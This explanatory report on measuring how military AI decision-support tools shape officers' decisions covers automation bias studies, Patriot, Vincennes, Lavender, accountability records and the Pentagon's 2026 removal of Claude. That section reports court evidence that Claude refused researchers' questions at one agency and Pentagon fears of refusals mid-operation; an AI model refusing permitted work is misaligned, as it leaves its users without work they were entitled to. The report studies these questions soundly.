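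Withholding the tool at random gives stronger evidence. In an exercise, the assessor can draw lots to decide which brigades have the tool, or on which days they have it. Chance then spreads differences in skill and workload across the groups with and without the tool. The assessor also has to choose whether to hide only the recommendation, which tests the effect of the advice, or remove the whole tool, which also tests the effect of the stock figures and the map.

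The main difficulty is that exercises are short. Suppose four brigades each make one decision a day for ten days, half of them with the tool. They choose to send emergency deliveries in 6 of the 20 decisions made with the tool (30 percent) and 10 of the 20 made without it (50 percent). With so few decisions, these results are compatible with anything from a drop of 50 percentage points to a rise of 10. Reliably detecting a 20-point difference like this one would take about 90 decisions in each group.

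Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. The tool might lead the staff to send 100 more shells to one battalion and 100 fewer to another, which leaves the total unchanged. If both groups receive the same scripted reports, the assessor can compare their orders one by one. Information also leaks between the groups. A brigade that had the forecast on Monday still remembers it when working without the tool on Tuesday, and officers without the tool may call friends who have it. In a real operation, few commanders would agree to withhold a tool that might prevent a shortage.

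Replaying past cycles avoids that risk. The assessor restores the data as they stood on, say, 40 past mornings and gives them to officers who weren't involved. Only half the officers see the tool's advice. This takes careful record-keeping, because databases often overwrite old figures with corrected ones. A replay also works for only one decision at a time. If an officer orders more shells on Monday than the brigade really did, the real stock figures for Tuesday no longer apply. Officers in a replay also don't fear that the guns will run out of shells, so they may decide differently than they would in a real operation.

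The simplest test is to switch the tool off for a day or two. If supply requests still go out on time for much the same quantities, but the staff has to work much later, the tool was mainly saving labour. If the requests don't go out at all, the staff depends on the tool to produce them, though the staff may still have been deciding the quantities. A short outage can understate dependence because people postpone work until the tool comes back. It can also overstate what the tool adds, because officers who haven't calculated by hand for a year may do worse than they did before they had it. The headquarters needs a working fallback before trying this.

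### The order to remove Claude

In 2026 the Pentagon unintentionally ran something like a switch-off test when it ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude, Maven's language model, from all its systems.

The dispute was over who sets the limits on military use. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. CSIS notes that the Pentagon had previously accepted these terms but demanded the right to "any lawful use" when renegotiating its contract. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports the Pentagon's argument that both categories have large grey areas, and that the military can't be expected to negotiate individual cases with a private company when it has its own standards for using the tools it buys.

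Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, also worried that the model might refuse a request during an operation. After the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Anthropic asked Palantir whether its AI had played a part. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the inquiry routine, while the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access. Michael said the leadership then had a "whoa moment" about how much it might depend on one software provider.

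The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. In August a federal judge in California set one aside as retaliation for the company's publicly stated views. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court considered the Pentagon's fears reasonable, given evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that the law didn't require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

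Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question broad enough for all its judges to settle (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November.

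### How hard was Claude to replace?

On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for replacing Anthropic's products. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start replacing those used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that connecting another model to classified networks took a lot of work.

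*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Military Times, cites two people familiar with Maven who said it used many prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A contractor expected recertification for military use to take months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Others delayed giving up Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows.

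Breaking Defense (2026) worked out from two nearly identical memos that the deadline had slipped from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He added that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

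On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. Michael's account and theirs could both be true if the remaining use was outside Maven, but the BBC's report doesn't establish whether it was. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and would want the replacement to look easy, while contractors who had built their work around Claude might stress the difficulty.

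Even so, the evidence of technical dependence is strong. Developers had written Maven's workflows for one model, and replacing that model took at least weeks and probably months. Lauren Kahn, a researcher on the West Point experiment and a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems are "not just plug and play".

It is much harder to conclude that commanders' decisions depended on Claude. The months needed to replace it don't show this, because an army would also need months to replace its payroll software, which doesn't advise commanders. The people Reuters interviewed mostly described using Claude to write code, search data and build workflows. Their reluctance to give it up is good evidence that it saved them work. The BBC's sources said that staff also used Claude and other models to help identify potential targets, so its output may well have been used in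 important decisions. But none of these accounts describes an order that came out differently after Claude was gone. Staff who went back to Excel may have reached the same answers more slowly.

Removing Claude was also a poor experiment. Other models took over its work, so commanders never had to manage without a language model. If their orders stayed the same, the advice may not have mattered, or the new models may have given the same advice. If the orders changed, changes in the war could easily have been the cause.

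A headquarters could have learned more by saving a few dozen sets of stock reports before the change, along with Claude's answers to routine questions about them. It could then have put the same questions to the new model and given the reports to two groups of officers, one with Claude's answers and the other with the new model's, both unlabelled. A difference in what the two groups ordered would have shown that the choice of model affected decisions. Comparing them with a third group, given only the reports, would have shown whether having either model's answers affected decisions.

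Requests for exemptions from the deadline may provide useful records. The Pentagon let commands request them only for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Each request had to include a plan for managing the risks. If any commands applied, their requests should identify the tasks they believed they couldn't do without Claude. An auditor could check whether those tasks included any decisions.

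## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance on the tool

Besides counting how often officers change their orders to match the tool's advice, an assessor has to find out how often they follow the tool when it is wrong and how often they reject it when it is right. If officers changed 30 orders and the advice was wrong each time, the headquarters would have done better without the tool.

*Automation bias* means relying on a tool's output more than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting the output even when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Both can occur in the same headquarters.

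### How misplaced trust arises

Automation bias usually begins with less checking. For example, an S-4 who phones three batteries every morning might stop after a month of hearing figures that match the tool's. Kahn and colleagues describe people handing over the mental work to the system and watching both the system and the task less closely. Time pressure makes this worse, because checking is the easiest step to skip. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* also describes a worry that soldiers may take less care if they can blame the software afterwards.

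A good record also encourages people to stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. That isn't a reason for headquarters to prefer worse tools, because a more accurate tool can still lead to fewer bad orders even when staff catch a much smaller share of its errors. Suppose a tool that makes 1,000 recommendations improves from 90 to 99 percent accuracy. Staff who used to miss 30 of its 100 errors might now miss 8 of its 10.

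People can make an error of commission by acting on the tool's wrong advice, for example by sending 400 shells to a battery that needs 100. They can also make an error of omission by failing to act because the tool gave no warning, for example by sending no shells to a battery that has run out.

Under-reliance has different causes from over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research showing that people distrust a system more once they have seen it fail, even if it is usually very reliable. People who are confident in their own ability also tend to reject advice. Correcting over-reliance does not correct under-reliance, or vice versa, and the same officer can show both. An officer who tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the tool would, on average, accept half of its wrong advice and reject half of its right advice.

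### What the West Point experiment measured

In the West Point experiment, researchers tried to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance by letting cadets and members of the public revise their answers after hearing from an AI or human adviser. Participants compared each aircraft with a guide to wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They had five practice pictures with feedback before the ten that counted. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

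Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only trials with AI advice on the five easier pictures, where a careful person could check the answer against the guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent).

These figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because about half of the trials offered correct advice. The researchers also analysed only the 870 trials with wrong advice, adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI, and knowledge and experience of AI. They estimated automation bias at 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent range 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

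Most of the increase comes from the smaller denominator. If half of the trials offered wrong advice, the unadjusted rates are:

Cadets: 20 ÷ 258 = 7.8 percent

Public: 143 ÷ 796 = 18.0 percent

In both pairs of figures, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. Comparing the cadets' 3.9 percent with the public's 18.2 percent would greatly exaggerate the gap, because those figures come from different pairs.

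The aversion figures are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, again as shares of all the trials. They counted people as averse if they received right advice and didn't switch, but someone who had already given the right answer had no reason to switch. They say they analysed only AI advice that contradicted the first answer, but the analysis seems to include other trials too. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the expected total without that restriction is about 524 trials, and they analysed 516. So the 44 percent probably includes many cadets who already agreed with the adviser.

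If the cadets got 77 percent right, as they did in the practice rounds, only about 60 of the 516 trials would have combined a wrong first answer with correct advice. The paper doesn't report how often cadets rejected the advice in those trials, so its finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias is doubtful. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

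The automation-bias result is stronger, but it has limits. The participants were cadets, not experienced staff officers, and 45 percent of those invited completed the survey. The public had answered three years before the cadets. The task did not involve supplies and covered only errors of commission. Because the advice was wrong half the time, the experiment couldn't test what happens after months of correct output.

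### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful. The cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on AI knowledge, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public leaned towards agreeing. But the gap in automation bias between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, which did not itself predict automation bias in that analysis. West Point also selects its students, so the cadets may have been more careful before they arrived.

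A curved relationship could explain why AI background appeared not to matter. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the 702 whom the later study compared with the cadets. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to AI advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. A linear adjustment could miss this pattern. Because the later study reuses those 702 people, it only partly confirms Horowitz and Kahn's findings.

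Surveys of senior officers measure trust in AI rather than reliance on it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in hypothetical military AI systems. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It fell to 0.47 for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

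That sounds like algorithm aversion, but the survey can't show whether the officer would reject good advice when tired and facing a deadline. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An assessor should therefore measure what officers do and use trust questionnaires only as background.

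*Black Box Warfare* tested a situation closer to a real military decision. Shereshevsky (2026) describes the experiment, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting tool. They were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool, especially if many civilians might die. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

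Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations. Participants trusted the tool less than they trusted human officers, but they could have trusted both too much. One of Schneier's readers wondered whether people behaved differently because researchers were watching, which is a problem for any test of this kind.

### Six out of fifteen

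In the invented example of 200 ammunition orders, the tool and the officer disagreed 50 times. Suppose the assessor then establishes which of them was right:

| | Officer followed the tool | Officer kept the first choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 24 | 11 | 35 |
| Tool wrong | 6 | 9 | 15 |

Over-reliance = 6 ÷ 15 = 40 percent

Under-reliance = 11 ÷ 35 = 31 percent

The choice of denominator matters as much here as it did at West Point. The same six mistakes are 12 percent of the disagreements but 3 percent of all orders, and a vendor could truthfully report only the lower figure as the rate at which officers wrongly followed the tool.

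Fifteen cases is also a very small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for 6 out of 15 runs from about 20 to 64 percent, so these officers might accept anywhere from one in five to nearly two in three wrong recommendations. For under-reliance, the interval is 19 to 48 percent. With intervals this wide, the assessor can't tell which problem is worse. To estimate over-reliance to within about plus or minus 10 percentage points, the assessor would need about 92 disagreements in which the tool was wrong. At the same rate of errors, that would take more than 1,200 orders.

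The table also shows that officers had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They followed the tool 69 percent of the time when it was right and 40 percent when it was wrong. But they ended up with the right order in only 33 of the 50 disagreements (24 + 9), while following the tool every time would have given 35. Lushenko cites research in which people working with machines did worse than the better of the two alone.

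These counts alone don't justify the headquarters letting the tool decide. The six wrong recommendations that officers accepted might have left guns without ammunition, while rejecting the 11 right ones might only have sent some trucks on unnecessary journeys. The assessor should record the consequences of each mistake as well as the number of mistakes.

If the officer chose 400 shells, the tool recommended 300 and the battery needed 350, both were wrong by the same amount and the case belongs in a separate category. If a surprise attack raised the battery's need to 600 shells, an order for 400 that morning may still have been reasonable. Two experienced logisticians could therefore judge each case using only the information available when the order was made, without knowing which choice came from the tool.

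The 150 orders on which the tool and the officer agreed also need some checking, because the table would not show mistakes they both made.

### Planting errors

An assessor can plant mistakes in the tool's output during an exercise or a replay of past decisions, rather than wait for real ones. The tool might read 40 pallets as 40 shells, use yesterday's count or send ammunition to a battery that has already moved. Someone outside the test must hold a list of the errors and stop any affected order before it reaches a real depot.

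A careful officer must be able to find each error in the time available, for example by checking a delivery note or phoning a sergeant. If nothing could have revealed the error, accepting it isn't evidence of over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues used only the easier pictures for the same reason.

Errors should also be rare, because officers will soon start checking everything if half the recommendations are absurd. Suppose 12 officers each make 40 decisions and one recommendation in 20 is wrong. That gives 24 planted errors among 480 decisions, enough to measure a 40 percent rate of over-reliance to within about 20 percentage points. A harder test would give officers several days of correct output before the first error appears.

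An assessor who tests officers with wrong advice needs two comparison groups. One group should see the same cases with correct advice, because otherwise an officer who rejects all advice would get a perfect score. The other should see the cases with no advice, because people make mistakes without software too. If 10 percent of officers order the wrong quantity without advice and 40 percent do so with wrong advice, the wrong advice accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points.

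Recording whether the officer checked anything helps distinguish an officer who rejects a planted error after phoning the battery from one who rejects it out of dislike for the software.

### Units that stay silent

A tool can cause harm by failing to show a problem. To test for errors of omission, the assessor removes one battery's stock report, makes sure no alert appears, and waits to see whether anyone contacts the battery before its stock falls to the reorder point. In another version, the assessor leaves the report in place but switches off the low-stock alert.

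The omission rate is the share of these cases in which nobody acts in time. Suppose staff with the tool miss 8 of 20 silent batteries and staff with a paper list of units miss 3 of 20. The tool may have made the staff less alert, because a paper list has an empty space beside the missing unit while a screen sorted by urgency may leave the unit out. With only 20 cases each, the difference could be due to chance.

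Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, warns that AI-enabled workflows can determine which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. If the workflow leaves out a silent battery, for example, a log of accepted and rejected recommendations would not show the error.

### Approval times and override rates

A short gap between a recommendation and its approval doesn't prove that nobody checked, because the officer may have compared the stock reports beforehand. Timing the check itself is more informative. If opening the battery's report and comparing the numbers takes at least 40 seconds, and the log shows that the officer opened nothing and approved the recommendation within five seconds, the officer probably didn't check. A long gap is also weak evidence of a check, since the officer might have been doing something else.

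The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers change or reject, is even harder to interpret. These three invented headquarters each handled 200 recommendations and overrode six, a rate of 3 percent:

| Headquarters | Tool's errors | What officers overrode | Wrong orders sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | All 6 errors | 0 |
| Centre | 30 | 6 of the 30 errors | 24 |
| South | 6 | 6 correct recommendations | 12 |

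Officers at North made the right decision every time. Officers at Centre accepted 80 percent of the tool's errors. Officers at South accepted all six of the errors the tool made there and also replaced six good recommendations with bad orders. An evaluator can't distinguish these headquarters by their override rates without separately checking whether the recommendations were right.

A sudden change in the override rate is worth investigating. If overrides fall from 15 percent to 3 percent in a month, the developers may have improved the tool, or a new commander may have started asking officers to explain every override.

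### Patriot and the Vincennes

People have blamed military disasters on too much trust in automation and on too little. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in two of its 11 launches, killing three people. It shot down the F-18 after the Army had introduced new measures to keep humans in control. CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for 35 years, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's warning that a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into "a de facto fully automated system".

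Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the first 30 days of combat included nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had assessed every sortie and mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would still have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Likewise, when real shortages are rare, even an accurate shortage-alert tool may give many false warnings.

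In 1988, the missile cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of under-reliance. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The Stanley Center gives the opposite account, in which Aegis wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and the crew trusted it too much.

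The two accounts can't both be right about what Aegis indicated. An investigator would need the system's recorded data and evidence of what each crew member saw and said to decide between them. A headquarters that wants to investigate a bad supply order has to save the same kinds of records, because the final order doesn't show whether the officer trusted the tool or ignored it.

Asking whether the crew trusted the machine too much or too little can also distract from faults in the machine. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) uses both cases to argue that flaws in buying and developing software contribute to military accidents. It also describes a fault that teaching crews to be more sceptical would not have repaired. A Patriot computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they did not prioritise it because they doubted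 that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli tool that searches data on suspected combatants and has generated targeting recommendations in Gaza. Responsible Statecraft repeats a claim by +972 Magazine that approval became a rubber stamp that took a few seconds. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted by one of Schneier's readers, says that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. It adds that many operators reportedly approved recommendations in as little as 20 seconds.

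Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they write that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement.

Even if the 20-second figure is accurate, "as little as" describes the fastest approvals rather than typical ones. An officer might also have spent an hour on the file before pressing the button. But the workload makes fast approval plausible. Reviewing 37,000 recommendations would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

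The *Black Box Warfare* experiment doesn't settle the dispute, although it used Israeli personnel. Participants who are cautious in a study may act differently after weeks of war, with a superior demanding more targets. Three kinds of evidence could resolve the dispute: the full range of approval times, records of what operators opened before approving, and an independent check of a sample of both approved and rejected recommendations. The published accounts include none of this evidence. Until they do, neither side's version is reliable evidence of how often operators wrongly followed the tool.

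### Training, screens and second checks

Training is the usual remedy for misplaced trust, and the West Point result gives it some support. But if Horowitz and Kahn are right about the curve, a short introductory course could make wary soldiers who know little about AI overconfident. The Army should test officers with planted errors before and after its eight-hour Maven course, and again some months later. A good course would reduce over-reliance without making officers reject more correct advice.

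Better screens can reduce over-reliance even among well-trained people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita studied aviation cases in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (CSET, 2024) and found that interfaces contributed to automation bias even among pilots. For a supply tool, it would make sense to put the time of the last count beside every stock figure and keep units that haven't reported at the top of the list.

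Explanations are less certain to help. In the Israeli experiment, more information made people as willing to act on the tool's advice as on a human officer's, which is an improvement if the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, and that designs that make people verify the output work best. A headquarters should therefore run the planted-error test on any new explanation before adopting it.

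A second person can catch mistakes that the first missed, but only if that person uses different information. If two officers each miss 40 percent of errors independently, both will miss 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4). If they read the same wrong figure on the same screen, the second officer may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Checking every order this way would use up much of the time the tool saves, so a headquarters might reserve it for large or unusual orders and a random sample of the rest.

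Probasco and colleagues recommend that units appoint a "Responsible AI officer" to record both system flaws and user mistakes, as safety officers already do with accidents. Over a year, these records could include rare errors that a short test would miss. They would be less useful if officers expected punishment for reporting their own mistakes.

### When the order is at fault

All of these remedies assume that the officer trusts the tool too much. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders might instead instruct staff to trust it more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, the senior officers who wrote the orders made the mistake, whatever the legal position of the person who acted on the tool's output.

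Patriot crews had an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings, according to Horowitz and Kahn. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis and conclude that organisations can use the same technology differently. An organisation's doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into its work. If Kahn and colleagues are right about Lavender, the rules commanders set may matter more in that case than the psychology of individual operators.

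A supply headquarters could create the same problem by letting officers approve the tool's draft with one click but requiring them to write a page of justification to change it. Many would approve doubtful drafts, especially late at night, and their low override rate would look like confidence in the tool.

An assessor can test whether the written-justification rule causes over-reliance by running the planted-error cases again without it, keeping the time limit and everything else the same. If officers accepted 40 percent of the errors with the rule but accept only 15 percent without it, the rule caused much of the over-reliance, and the headquarters should change it before paying for more training. If the rate stays near 40 percent, the cause is more likely to be the officers' habits, the screen or a shortage of time.

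## Establishing who answers for a decision the tool shaped

If a headquarters' rules push officers into approving bad drafts, the officer who approved one shouldn't be the only person to answer for the resulting order. Working out who else should is hard, partly because people use "accountability" to mean at least four different things.

*Command responsibility* means that a commander answers for what the command does, including what subordinates do with software the commander has never used. (International lawyers also use the phrase more narrowly, to mean a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes.) *Legal liability* means that a court can punish someone or make them pay compensation. A *duty to explain* means that someone must tell a superior, a legislature or the public what happened and why. The *ability to correct* means that someone can change what went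 wrong, such as a data feed, a screen or a standing order.

The person who answers for a decision often isn't the person who can fix the tool that shaped it. A brigade commander who answers for an ammunition shortage usually can't repair the data feed behind it. The engineer who can repair it may work for a contractor and not have to explain the fault to anyone in the brigade. If the Army relieves the commander, the feed will still be broken for the next one.

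### A battery runs out

Suppose an artillery battery reports 600 shells at six on Tuesday evening. Overnight the data team changes the feed, and the battery's reports stop reaching the tool. The battery fires 20 shells an hour and reports 360 at six on Wednesday morning, but the brigade's screen still shows 600. At four that afternoon the tool recommends no delivery, the S-4 agrees, and the commander signs the day's supply order. The battery has 160 shells left and runs out at midnight. A delivery takes six hours, so trucks ordered at four would have arrived in time.

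The battery reported its stock correctly twice. It couldn't see the brigade's screen, so it could only have learned that the second report had gone missing by asking for confirmation. But by early evening it knew that it was running low and that no truck was on the way. It could have prevented the shortage by phoning before six, when it still had 120 shells.

The data team knew what it had changed, and its logs would have shown that a battery which normally reported every 12 hours had stopped reporting. But the team didn't know that the battery was firing, so the missing reports may not have looked urgent. Whether the team was at fault depends largely on whether anyone had given it the job of watching for missing reports.

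The vendor's engineers designed the software to leave the old number on the screen when a report fails to arrive, though they could have made the figure disappear or turn grey. The vendor knew nothing about the shells, but it knew how its software handled missing reports and should have told the brigade during training.

The S-4 saw a count of 600 and could have wondered why a battery in action had used no ammunition since the previous evening. How fair that criticism is depends on what the screen showed. If it showed when the count was taken, the officer missed a plain warning. If it showed "updated 15:59" because the page had just refreshed, it would have misled a careful officer too.

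The commander answers for the shortage whether or not he or she took precautions against it. Although the commander had less reason than anyone to doubt this number, he or she had the most power over the conditions that produced it. The commander could have told the staff to phone any unit whose count was more than 12 hours old, or barred changes to the feed during operations unless someone tested the feed afterwards.

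Nobody in this example was reckless, and the shortage would be unlikely to lead to a court case. An assessor who wants to prevent another shortage should find out whether the screen shows the age of each count and who is responsible for noticing when reports stop.

### Rebuilding a past decision

The best test of whether a headquarters can answer for its decisions is to have a reviewer who wasn't involved reconstruct a sample of them. The assessor picks perhaps 20 past decisions at random. For each one, the reviewer tries to establish what data the tool showed, how old the data were, which version of the software was running, what the tool advised, who approved the decision and why.

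The assessor has to choose decisions at random because a headquarters that picks its own examples will pick well-documented ones. The sample should also include decisions to do nothing. In the example, the important decision was to hold back a truck, and no order records it. The assessor can find these decisions by drawing a unit and a time at random, such as "this battery, Wednesday afternoon", and asking what the headquarters decided about that unit at that time.

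The person rebuilding the decision should work from the records before interviewing the staff. If the staff can fill most of the gaps in the records, the headquarters is relying on their memories, which it will lose when they move to other posts.

Later corrections to the data can make a careful officer look negligent. If the data team repairs the feed on Thursday and loads the missing reports, anyone who then looks up Wednesday afternoon's stock will find 360 shells, counted at six that morning, and may conclude that the S-4 ignored a falling stock. The usual remedy is for the database to record both when each figure was true and when the database received it. An investigator can then recover which figures the tool had at four o'clock on Wednesday.

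Each question needs its own record:

| Question | Record needed | How headquarters lose it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tool show? | A saved copy of the figures and warnings on the officer's screen | Corrections overwrite the old figures |
| How old were the data? | The time of each count, separate from the time the tool received it | The database keeps only the time of the last update |
| Which version was running? | Version numbers for the software, language model and data feed, along with settings such as alert thresholds | An update replaces the old version, or an officer edits a home-made application without logging it |
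| What did it advise? | The recommendation and alternatives as the officer saw them, or a note that there were none | Staff assume they can ask the tool again later |
| Who approved it? | The person's name and role, the time, and the order as sent | The night shift shares one log-in |
| Why? | A sentence the officer wrote at the time | The officer gives a reason months later, knowing how things turned out |

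Suppose the records identify the approver in all 20 cases, the tool's advice in 15, the data shown in 11, the version in 9, the age of the data in 7 and the reason in 6, and that only 4 cases (20 percent) have all six answers. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 8 to 42 percent.

Even careful headquarters often lack a complete set of records for a decision. If a staff keeps each kind of record 90 percent of the time, and the gaps occur independently, it will have all six for only about half its decisions (0.9⁶ = 0.53). The separate scores are more useful than the combined one because they show which records to fix. In this example, the headquarters always knows who was responsible for a decision but seldom knows how old the information was when that person used it.

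A complete record lets someone investigate whether a headquarters made a good decision and whether the tool changed it, but passing this test doesn't show either.

### When the tool changes every few days

Frequent updates make it hard to recover the version of the tool behind a decision. The XVIII Airborne Corps had 62 updates in ten months, or about one every five days. At that rate, the software would have changed about 18 times by the time someone investigated a three-month-old order. Frequent updates often help soldiers by fixing faults sooner, but the team has to keep the old versions and a list of what each update changed.

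A language model's answers are even harder to reconstruct, because the same model may answer the same question differently the next day. The model may also no longer be available. Because the Pentagon removed Claude from its systems, an investigator probably can't rerun a question from February 2026 on the model that Maven used then. The only safe approach is to save each answer when the officer receives it.

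Saving the text would take little storage. A token is roughly four characters of English, so the 20 billion tokens that Maven handled on its busiest reported day would be about 80 gigabytes, less than many phones can hold. Images and video would need far more space. The harder part is probably protecting a classified archive and persuading tired officers to write down their reasons. Officers should give a reason whether they accept the tool's advice or change it, so that neither choice is easier.

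The Pentagon has begun to require some of these records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. It requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, and developers remain fully accountable for code that AI wrote. These records would help an investigator find out how a team built part of a tool, but not what output the finished tool gave an S-4 at a particular time.

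### What the rules cover

The US policy cited most often in this debate is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, whose current version dates from 2023. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), designers must ensure that the people in charge of such weapons can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons check this.

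The directive is about weapons, so it doesn't cover a tool that counts shells, and it probably doesn't cover one that recommends targets for a person to choose from. It is less clear whether it covers software that recommends targets and also passes the approved fire order to the guns. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

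Wood and colleagues treat decision support and autonomous weapons separately because they raise different problems. One worry about decision support is that the way software frames a choice may weaken the judgement of the person making it. A rule about how a weapon behaves after launch doesn't address that problem.

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. As of November 2026, there appears to be no public notice of a new version, so an assessor should check for one before relying on the 2023 wording.

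According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the memorandum is meant to preserve clear lines of accountability. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), a legal summary, says the accountability section bans the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. It also makes commanders and agency directors accountable for keeping up with privacy and civil-liberties rules. But these provisions, which make up most of the section, don't settle who answers when a battery runs out of shells.

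The memorandum's section on reliability may matter more for supply tools. Agencies' contracts must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system. If the Pentagon enforces this strictly, it will find it harder to blame a vendor for an update that nobody in the military knew about. Vendors may also find it harder to correct a fault quickly on their own.

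The US military's targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it, contains the clearest statement of who answers for a decision. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine holds commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tool they use. The doctrine warns against over-relying on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't provide them. It also describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it.

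This doctrine covers targeting, not supplies. The current edition isn't public, and the newest one available is from 2018, so an outside assessor has to rely on Bloomberg's account of the rules commanders now follow.

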